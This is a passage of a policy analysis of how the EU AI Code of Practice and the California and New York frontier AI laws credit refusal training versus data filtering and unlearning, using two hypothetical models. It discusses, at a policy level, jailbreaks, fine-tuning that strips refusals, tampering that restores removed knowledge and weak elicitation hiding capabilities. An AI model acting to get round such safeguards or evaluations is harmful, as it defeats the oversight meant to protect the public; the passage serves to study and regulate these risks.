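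Whether Model F reaches the tier depends on whether the 60% counts, and the minimums in Appendix 3.2 suggest that it does. Any user can paste text into a prompt, and much of what a filter like the one in O'Brien et al. removes is published science that a determined misuser could find. Evaluators have to test Model F with a search tool in any case if the developer plans to connect it to one.

The developer could reasonably object that a person could read the same documents without the model. The Code requires external validity, meaning that a test result must be a fair guide to what happens outside the test. It also requires developers to compare scores with human baselines where these apply. If people who had the documents but no model scored nearly 60%, Model F's score would be little evidence that the model adds much, whereas a human score of 35% would mean that it adds a good deal.

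The Code seems to favour counting the 60% towards the tier and dealing with the objection in the risk estimate, because tiers measure capability and the estimate covers how much harm would follow. On that reading, Models R and F are in the same tier, and Model F gets no credit for its filter at this step. If the developer had set the threshold at 65%, Model R would still be in the tier but Model F would be below it. Model F would then have avoided the tier's required safeguards because of its filter.

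If the developer wants to publish Model F's weights, evaluators would also have to try restoring its biology knowledge through further training, as a misuser could. The experiments don't reliably predict the result, because filtered models withstood very different amounts of tampering in different studies.

### Where the method can fail

The Code contains no scores, no list of required tests and no common threshold for danger, so two developers could put equally capable models in different tiers and both follow Measure 4.1. The wording of a tier also determines how much credit a developer can get for removing a capability. Model F would stay below a tier defined by unaided knowledge of hazardous biology, but it might reach one defined by how much a model helps someone with a library and a search engine.

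Some checks limit this freedom. Developers must justify their tiers in a document that the AI Office receives unredacted. They must also record and explain each later change, which makes it harder to adjust a tier quietly after a bad result. According to the European Commission, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office is meant to make signatories apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could bring developers' tiers closer together, but the Code doesn't require it to.

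Weak elicitation is a more serious problem for capability removal than for refusals. Evaluators can recognise a refusal, but hidden knowledge looks the same as missing knowledge until someone elicits it. A little further training can bring unlearned knowledge back, so an evaluator who skipped that training would put an unlearned model in too low a tier.

The Code gives further training as an example of elicitation, but requires evaluators to do it only when the misusers in the scenario could do it too. If customers can't train a hosted model, its developer might defend the lower tier reached without further training, though that defence would fail if somebody stole the weights. Developers write the scenarios themselves, so a developer that considers only unskilled misusers also lowers the standard for its own tests. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, but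 a developer can't easily choose the size of that margin without knowing what its tests missed.

The AI Office could catch such mistakes by testing models itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Shortly before enforcement began, its evaluation unit reportedly had 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the Code's chairs had backed a proposal for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely on developers' reports for most models and run its own tests on a few.

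Appendix 2 reduces the requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares a new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the developer needn't hire outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers access to a helpful-only version after release. The reference model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and the developer has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

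To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks" of both general ability and the specific risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The benchmark condition is the weakest because it is unclear how much retraining or tool-building a quick benchmark has to include. Developers must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to the elicitation rules, but Appendix 3 presents those rules as part of the full assessment. A model whose biology knowledge was poorly removed could match a harmless predecessor on a short set of questions and avoid testing by the outsiders most likely to recover that knowledge.

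The requirement on general ability prevents a developer from filtering biology out of a much stronger model and then using this route for biological risk, because the stronger model would not meet the general benchmark condition. This is strict on a developer whose filter worked, but it keeps the most capable new models in the full assessment. The comparison also covers safety mitigations. A new model loses the exemption if it has as much knowledge as its predecessor but refuses less reliably, and the developer can foresee a material increase in risk as a result. This is the only point before the choice of safeguards at which the quality of a model's refusals can change how the Code treats it.

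## How the EU Code judges safeguards and the release of weights

Once a model reaches a risk tier, its developer has to show that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Refusal training starts to count at this step, because the developer can now point to how the model behaves as well as what it can do. Refusal training counts for less if attackers can easily remove or bypass it, and publishing the weights makes this much easier.

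### The list in Measure 5.1

The main rule, Measure 5.1 in the European Commission's text of the Code, requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The developer must judge this "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The measure lists eight examples of mitigations. Data filtering is first and refusal training is third, but the text doesn't rank one above the other. The rest include filters on inputs and outputs, access limited to vetted users, and "other emerging safety mitigations". A developer may use any of these or something else, as long as the result meets the robustness requirement.

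The Code lists "filtering and cleaning training data" in general terms, so filtering out hazardous knowledge such as virology almost certainly qualifies as a mitigation. But it illustrates the method with data that could give a model bad propensities, such as "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are records of written reasoning that don't reflect how a model actually reached its answer. Developers remove such data to change how a model behaves, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology to change what their models knew.

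Unlearning isn't on the list. A developer could present it as a change to the model's behaviour, alongside refusal training, or as an emerging mitigation, but the same test applies either way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 needn't retrain or unlearn them where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. But that passage concerns copyright and the summary of training data, so it offers no guidance on dangerous capabilities.

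Recital (f), one of the Code's introductory statements of principle, is more helpful to capability removal. It encourages "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering fits this description better than discarding whole documents does, but a precise classifier on a hosted model could also fit it. The recital also supports recognizing developers who can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. A developer can cite this in support of an unlisted method, but the method still has to pass the test in Measure 5.1.

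The Code went through three drafts, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of 10 July 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was meant to streamline, clarify and simplify, according to its introduction. It had sixteen safety and security commitments, and the final text has ten. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's measures with what leading developers were already doing. Refusal training, input and output filters and staged access were all common practice by then, which may be why Measure 5.1 lists the available tools without ranking them.

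### What a developer has to prove

The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". Under its glossary, however, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum requirement. Since Measure 5.1 requires mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust", a developer can't defend a fragile safeguard by showing that the whole industry uses it. The natural reading is that the safeguards have to be robust as a package, because their purpose under Commitment 5 is to make the overall risk acceptable. Imperfect refusals may therefore be good enough when combined with a strong external classifier.

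Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more the case for release depends on them. To put Model R in a tier, evaluators switch its refusals off. Testing those refusals as a safeguard takes a separate experiment, in which evaluators turn them back on and try to break them. For a filtered model, the tier test and the safeguard test largely overlap, since in both the evaluators try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model or supplying documents. A developer that filtered its data and tested the result properly at the tier step has already done much of the testing that Appendix 3.3 requires.

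The appendix lists three considerations: whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last is a particular problem for refusals, as the UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreaking technique showed.

"Sufficiently" robust must mean good enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. No hosted model could pass if safeguards had to be unbreakable, because the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also led the working group that drafted the Code's rules on technical mitigation. A developer has to argue that its safeguards are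 good enough from particulars such as how much skill and time a jailbreak takes and what the attacker gets from it.

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Without one, two developers could run different attacks on similar refusals and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

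The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is meant to absorb some of this uncertainty. It has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and the possibility that attackers circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. The margin's purpose suggests that a developer relying on refusals should need a wider margin than one whose model lacks the capability, because attackers often beat refusals. However, the Code gives no method for calculating the margin, and a developer that picked a small one would have to justify it only in its own documents.

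Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined, taking the margin into account, that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as far as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Adding a safeguard can therefore make a model releasable. For example, if the developer of Model R found the risk unacceptable with refusals alone, it could add a classifier that screens biology requests, repeat the attacks and release the model if the risk was now acceptable.

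Measure 7.3(2) requires the developer's Model Report to describe every safety mitigation, explain how each meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. For refusals on a hosted model, one such condition would be a widely shared jailbreak that also gets past the provider's filters. For a model trained on filtered data, it might be the publication of a well-organised collection of the documents that were removed. The developer must update the report when one of these conditions occurs, so a candid list of limitations commits it to watching for them.

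### How release changes the test

Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists possible sources of risk, which developers use when they first identify a model's risks. The list includes "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider that people can train its refusals away before it chooses any safeguards.

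The reference in Measure 5.1 to the release strategy could be read in two ways. A developer of open-weight models might argue that the measure requires only safeguards that are feasible for the chosen form of release. Nobody can monitor the users of a downloaded model, so monitoring would not be required and built-in refusals would be the best available safeguard. On the stricter reading, a safeguard has to withstand the attacks that the form of release makes possible. One of the measure's two examples of attacks is fine-tuning, which anyone who has the weights can do.

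The stricter reading is more convincing. The purpose of safeguards under the Code is to make the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 forbids release if the risk remains unacceptable. A developer can't meet that standard by showing that it did its best with the safeguards possible under open release. Under recital (i), the whole chapter should also be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

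Measure 5.1 includes the release decision in its list of safeguards. One example is staging access, which includes not publishing the weights at first. A developer can host a model for some months, learn how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights later. The developer would learn a good deal about jailbreaks in that time, but much less about tampering unless it let customers fine-tune the model and watched what they did.

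After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep gathering information about the model. A provider that hosts its model can study how people use it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatories, the AI Office presented this as a way to support risk assessment. The developer of an open-weight model sees only the use that passes through its own products. For other use, it has to rely on methods such as monitoring public forums, software repositories and known malware, which are also among the Code's examples. These methods can show that somebody has published a version without refusals, but they are unlikely to show who is using it to plan an attack.

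The reporting timetable also suits hosted models better. Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must justify the release but need not describe the safeguards and their limitations. This delay does little damage with a hosted model, because the provider can still change or withdraw it. An open-weight model could be on thousands of computers before the office learns that its refusals don't survive further training.

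Earlier contact between providers and the AI Office can fill the gap. The Commission's guidelines encourage providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training, and Stan reports that the Commission's new powers let it evaluate models before release. An evaluation can prevent an open-weight model's weights from spreading only if it takes place before release.

### Which duties end when the weights are public

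Commitment 6 requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft. At a minimum, they must protect against insiders and a well-equipped criminal group, which the glossary describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This supports refusal training indirectly, since a thief with the weights can remove the refusals in private.

The security duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, since there is then nothing left to steal. The Code doesn't spell out what happens when a developer publishes one version and keeps another. For example, a developer using the modular design of Roland and colleagues could publish a model without its virology module and reserve the full version for vetted laboratories. The sensible reading is that the duties continue for the full version, because its weights are still secret and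 dangerous, and for any unpublished helpful-only version.

Commitment 6 also exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would take the better free model instead. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only months, so a hosted model may qualify for the exemption fairly soon after it has been the best available. The comparison concerns capabilities, so refusals do not affect it.

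Capability removal complicates this exemption. An open-weight model might be better than a hosted one at nearly everything but lack knowledge of virology because its developer filtered the training data. A thief who wanted help with a virus would still have reason to steal the hosted model. The exemption doesn't specify whether a developer should compare general ability or the specific dangerous capability. The second comparison would fit the rule's purpose better, and it would stop one company's filtering from lowering the security requirements for another company's model.

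The exemption covers only security. Commitment 5 has no equivalent clause that excuses a developer from safety mitigations because a stronger model can already be downloaded. Some developers have nevertheless added "marginal-risk" clauses to their frameworks that might let them proceed because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. An open-weight developer that wanted to rely on rivals' downloadable models would have to meet that standard.

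The AI Act also has a limited exemption for open-source models. Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 53(2) frees qualifying developers from two documentation duties, and Article 54 frees them from having to appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must offer the model free of charge, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and none of the exempted duties concerns safeguards. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that public weights bring, but transparency doesn't make a model harder to misuse.

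Under the guidelines, a developer outside Europe can also avoid a provider's duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding its model from the EU market. If a European company then builds the model into a product, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. But people in the EU who ignore the licence can still download the weights.

### Who is responsible for a tampered model

Removing a model's refusals rarely makes someone a provider under the Act. The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training computation, the test uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 operations for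 a systemic-risk model.

Tampering uses far less computation than the Commission's threshold. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Under the Commission's test, someone could restore a model's hazardous biology knowledge, publish the result and still not count as a provider. One could argue from the broader wording that the change in risk was significant, regardless of the computation used. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present.

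The original developer bears the responsibility that the modifier escapes. The guidelines justify the one-third test partly on the ground that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that it should foresee smaller ones, and cheap fine-tuning to remove refusals is among the most foreseeable modifications of an open-weight model. A developer would struggle to justify leaving it out of the risk assessment on the ground that someone else did it.

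When customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's interface, responsibility is decided case by case. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would usually make the provider responsible. The provider would then have to assess the customised versions as part of its own model.

### Models R and F, hosted and published

Suppose that Model R, which scores 70% with refusals off, and Model F, which scores 60% when given the missing documents, are both in the developer's 50% tier. Both models then need safeguards that pass Measure 5.1.

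| | Model R (refusal training) | Model F (filtered data) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Can pass if refusals, filters and monitoring hold up together under attack | Can pass if the provider controls hazardous documents, search tools and fine-tuning |
| Weights published | Refusals earn almost no credit, so the risk at 70% must itself be acceptable | Filter can earn credit, depending on what retraining and supplied documents restore |

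Model R has a reasonable path to release if it is hosted. The 2% figure is only a starting point, because it measures ordinary harmful requests and the Code also requires the developer to consider attacks by skilled people. The developer would commission jailbreak attempts against the whole system, including its external safeguards, and report how long they took and how useful the answers were. It would also need good security, since its argument for release would fail if somebody stole the weights.

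If the developer publishes Model R's weights, most of that evidence becomes irrelevant. Making the model refuse more reliably wouldn't help, because the people the Code is concerned with would run the version that scores 70%. The developer could still publish if it showed that the model's risk was acceptable without any refusals, perhaps because the remaining steps towards a weapon are hard enough.

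When Model F is hosted, it depends less on external safeguards, because a jailbreak doesn't help a misuser much if the model lacks the information they want. The provider mainly has to control which documents reach the model, and it should screen any data that customers use for fine-tuning. Adding refusal training, which Model F lacks, would also be sensible, because the experiments with filtered models suggest that filtering and refusal training can work together.

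Publishing Model F is the hardest case to judge. Suppose evaluators give themselves the resources of a small criminal group, retrain the model on whatever virology they can collect and raise its unaided score from 30% to 44%, which is still below the 50% line. With a ten-point safety margin, the developer would treat anything above 40% as dangerous and the model would fail, but with a five-point margin it would pass. The Code doesn't determine which margin is right, so the result could depend on a choice the developer makes in advance.

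The developer would also have to address the 60% by showing that the model adds little for people who already have the documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that no combination of defences they tried held up against retraining and supplied text together, which makes this harder to show. Even so, the filter gives Model F's developer evidence about open release that Model R's developer can't produce.

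### Signatories and enforcement

Of the signatories, Mistral AI, IBM, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have released open-weight models, though for some of them these are secondary to stronger hosted models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia, which also publish weights, are not on the European Commission's list, and neither is Meta. Many of the smaller signatories are probably far below the systemic-risk threshold, in which case the safety chapter doesn't bind them in practice.

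The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It warns in its guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Measure 5.1 can therefore serve as the reference point even for a developer that never agreed to it. Signatories have a financial incentive to carry out their commitments, because the Commission may reduce a fine if they do. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, including many open-weight models.

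Outsiders can see little of how developers apply the robustness test. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, and Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Published examples of a developer working through Measure 5.1 for a named model are hard to find. Companies have instead given general accounts, such as the one from OpenAI that Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* shortly before enforcement began.

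The AI Office may have trouble comparing the reports it receives. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk, and their methods and baselines differ. The paper recommends that developers report tests of how well their safeguards resist biological misuse and specify a response for each capability threshold. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code.

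Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This seems overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessment and give it to the AI Office on request. However, the office has to know what to ask for, and the public never sees the record.

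Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of questions. Mätzler reports that the first round of requests, in August 2026, included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. These questions concern particular incidents and don't establish how robust a refusal or a filter has to be.

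Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories also asked for the capacity to check providers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

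Checking a hosted model requires the provider's cooperation, which can take time. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. The AI Office can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards itself on the day of release, but so can anyone who wants to misuse it.

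## What the California and New York laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, so refusal training and capability removal get whatever credit those rules give them. Neither law requires developers to show that their safeguards are robust enough to make a model's risk acceptable, as the EU Code does for developers that follow it. Both state legislatures first passed stricter bills, under which a safeguard's resistance to tampering would have mattered much more.

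### Who the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes. A data set with no virology content is still broad. Safety work therefore can't realistically take a model out of scope, as with the EU's computation threshold.

The full duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to write a framework or publish summaries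 of its risk assessments, and the main penalty provisions in both laws mention only large developers. Such a company could publish a model's weights with refusal training as the only safeguard, without having to explain why it thought that was enough.

People who alter someone else's model will usually have no duties under either law. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, and training the refusals out of a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of the 10^26-operation threshold. However, Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

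The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The March 2026 amendment dropped this provision. A company can now keep its largest model on its own servers and publish a smaller one distilled from it, and the smaller one may fall outside both laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, taking into account input from the open-source community and others.

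### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

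Refusal training can matter under this definition, which covers the likelihood of harm as well as what the model can do. A hosted model that reliably refuses to help with weapons is less likely to contribute to an attack. The same refusals reduce the risk from an open-weight model much less, since a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove them with further training.

The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model at each step. Filtering is least effective against hacking, and developers rely most on refusals there, so the laws largely leave out some of the misuse that refusals are supposed to prevent.

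Neither law also counts the risk from information that a model gives out if people could get it "in a substantially similar form" from a public source that isn't itself a foundation model. Much of the text that a biology filter removes is published science, so a developer could argue that a model which repeats it creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense and that the filter therefore removes none. This argument works for individual facts but is weaker when a model adapts a method to someone's equipment or explains why an experiment failed, because that help may have no public equivalent.

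### What a framework has to say

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, several of which are relevant to refusal training and capability removal. According to the text in AGORA, a developer in California must describe the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies mitigations based on those assessments. It must also explain how it reviews whether the mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

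Neither law defines "mitigations" or "adequacy". Neither mentions data filtering, unlearning, refusals or content classifiers, and neither ranks one kind of safeguard above another. The developer must describe how it reviews adequacy, but the laws don't specify which attackers a safeguard has to withstand. The EU Code does name fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks.

The word "capabilities" is some reason to ignore refusals when deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, because a model that could explain how to grow a dangerous virus has that capability even if it refuses. But developers set their own thresholds, and the laws contain no rules on elicitation. A developer doesn't have to test a helpful-only version, retrain the model or give it a search tool unless its framework commits it to doing so.

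California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, whereas New York's slightly different wording requires one that "describes in detail how" it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster calls the two requirements identical, but the codified version in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) still includes the words "in detail". A sentence promising safeguards in proportion to the risk might be enough in California, but New York could reasonably expect the developer to explain which safeguards it applies at which threshold and how it tests them.

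Frameworks must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. NIST guidance could therefore gain some legal force, but only to the extent that a developer commits to following it.

### How the laws treat published weights

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This plainly includes publishing the weights, since people who download a model can do all of these things. Neither law adds duties for open-weight models or exempts them from any, so a large developer must review its mitigations and publish a transparency report whether it releases the weights or opens a chat service. Giving outside testers a helpful-only version doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

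A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. If a company hosts a model for six months and then publishes the same weights, the model is arguably neither new nor modified, so the company may not have to publish a second report. Yet the risk has changed, because anyone can now train the refusals away. The company's framework would still apply to the decision to publish the weights, because that is a deployment.

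The rules on security and incidents also fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Frameworks must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights", which excludes weights already published. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states also require them to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Open licences generally allow modification, so someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model may not have done anything unauthorised. The developer might therefore not have to report a single resulting death, but it would have to if the death resulted from a thief stealing and altering a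 hosted model's weights.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo that Governor Hochul issued when she signed the original act in December 2025. The memo describes an agreement that would let a developer state the limits of its own knowledge when reporting an incident that involved a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party". The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) has no such clause. It requires reports of incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, but doesn't specify whether these include copies altered by unaffiliated third parties.

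### How the laws bind developers

Before these laws, frontier AI frameworks were largely voluntary. Now a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, even if the framework goes beyond what the statute requires. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold. Neither state lets private citizens sue over a breach of these duties.

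This arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague. If a company commits to retraining every open-weight model for 10,000 steps before release, it can be penalised for stopping at 1,000. A company that promises "appropriate testing" takes a much smaller legal risk. New York's requirement for detail may limit this vagueness, depending on how strictly the state applies it.

Developers can also change their frameworks without the state's approval, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the statutes are worded, a developer could drop a commitment that blocked a release, release the model and publish the revised framework some weeks later.

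The ban on materially false or misleading statements is harder to avoid through careful wording. A developer that released a model's weights and said refusal training prevented misuse would run a serious risk of violating the ban if its own tests had shown that brief fine-tuning removed the refusals. So would a developer that claimed unlearning had erased a capability when it knew that retraining restored it. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a developer that did little to check its claims, as long as its confidence was reasonable.

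A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. Unlike the EU's Model Report, it doesn't have to compare the risk with and without safeguards. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

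### The stricter bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it addressed altered copies of them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines post-training modification to include fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, and removing its safeguards. This covers retraining Model F, giving it the missing documents, and switching off Model R's refusals.

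Developers would have had to explain in detail how their tests assessed the risks of such modifications. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from causing critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack, or comparably grave harm. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. From 2026, independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. Refusal training would have provided little support for publishing a dangerous model's weights, because the developer had to consider what the model could do after someone removed that training.

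The definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheaply fine-tuned copies, although cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove refusals. The drafters probably meant the cost to describe the upper limit, beyond which the person doing the fine-tuning became a developer with their own duties. Under either reading, the duty to test the effects of modifications covered fine-tuning regardless of cost.

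Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous and the public might gain a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The message doesn't mention altered copies. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but didn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require testing of modified copies.

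New York's original act had similar provisions. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to describe in detail how it tested whether people could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm.

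A passage on harm caused by other people would have been especially relevant to data filtering. Under it, such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols". Filtering the training data is arguably an alternative design. If a developer published a model with refusal training alone and someone retrained it to help make a biological weapon, the attorney general could have argued that filtering would have reduced the danger. The argument would be much harder to make about hacking, which filtering does little to prevent.

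The March 2026 amendment removed the deployment ban and the duty to test for modification, and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 didn't require an annual audit, although Cooley lists one among the removed provisions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the audit requirement was in the bill as introduced.

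### Models R and F under the state laws

Suppose the developer of Models R and F has revenues above $500 million, trained each model with more than 10^26 operations, and uses a score of 50% on the hazardous biology test as a threshold in its framework. Both laws would then cover both models. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the test conditions the developer chose.

| Test conditions in the framework | Model R (refusal training) | Model F (filtered data) |
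|---|---|---|
| Model as shipped | Probably below the threshold, because it declines most of the questions | Below, at 30% |
| Refusals off, no documents supplied | Above, at 70% | Below, at 30% |
| Refusals off, missing documents supplied | Above, at 70% or more | Above, at 60% |

A developer that tests models as shipped gives Model R full credit for its refusals. The attorney general could object that a threshold tested this way doesn't identify dangerous capabilities, as both laws require. This is a good argument, but it rests on the word "capabilities", and the laws don't rule out the developer's method. If the developer instead turns the refusals off and supplies no documents, only the filter earns credit at the threshold. If it also supplies the documents, the filter earns no credit either.

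The framework alone determines the consequences of crossing the threshold. If the developer promises in its framework not to publish the weights of any model that scores above 50% with its refusals off, publishing Model R would break both laws. If the framework allows publication whenever the shipped model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, Model R qualifies, because it answers only 2%. The developer could then lawfully publish the weights, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about how long the refusals would last.

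Model F's developer has better evidence for open release, but the laws don't require anyone to treat that evidence as important. The developer's framework might require the same safeguards for Model F as for Model R, in which case it would get no credit for the filter. The developer would also have to describe the filter carefully. It could accurately report that Model F scores 30% unaided, but claiming that the model can't help with hazardous biology would be misleading given the 60%.

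SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have distinguished the two models more clearly. Under either bill, Model R's developer would have had to test it without its refusals and show that publishing a model able to reach 70% didn't create an unreasonable risk. Model F's developer would have had to test the model after retraining and with documents supplied, and could have relied on the filter if the results were good.

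### Whether disclosure is enough

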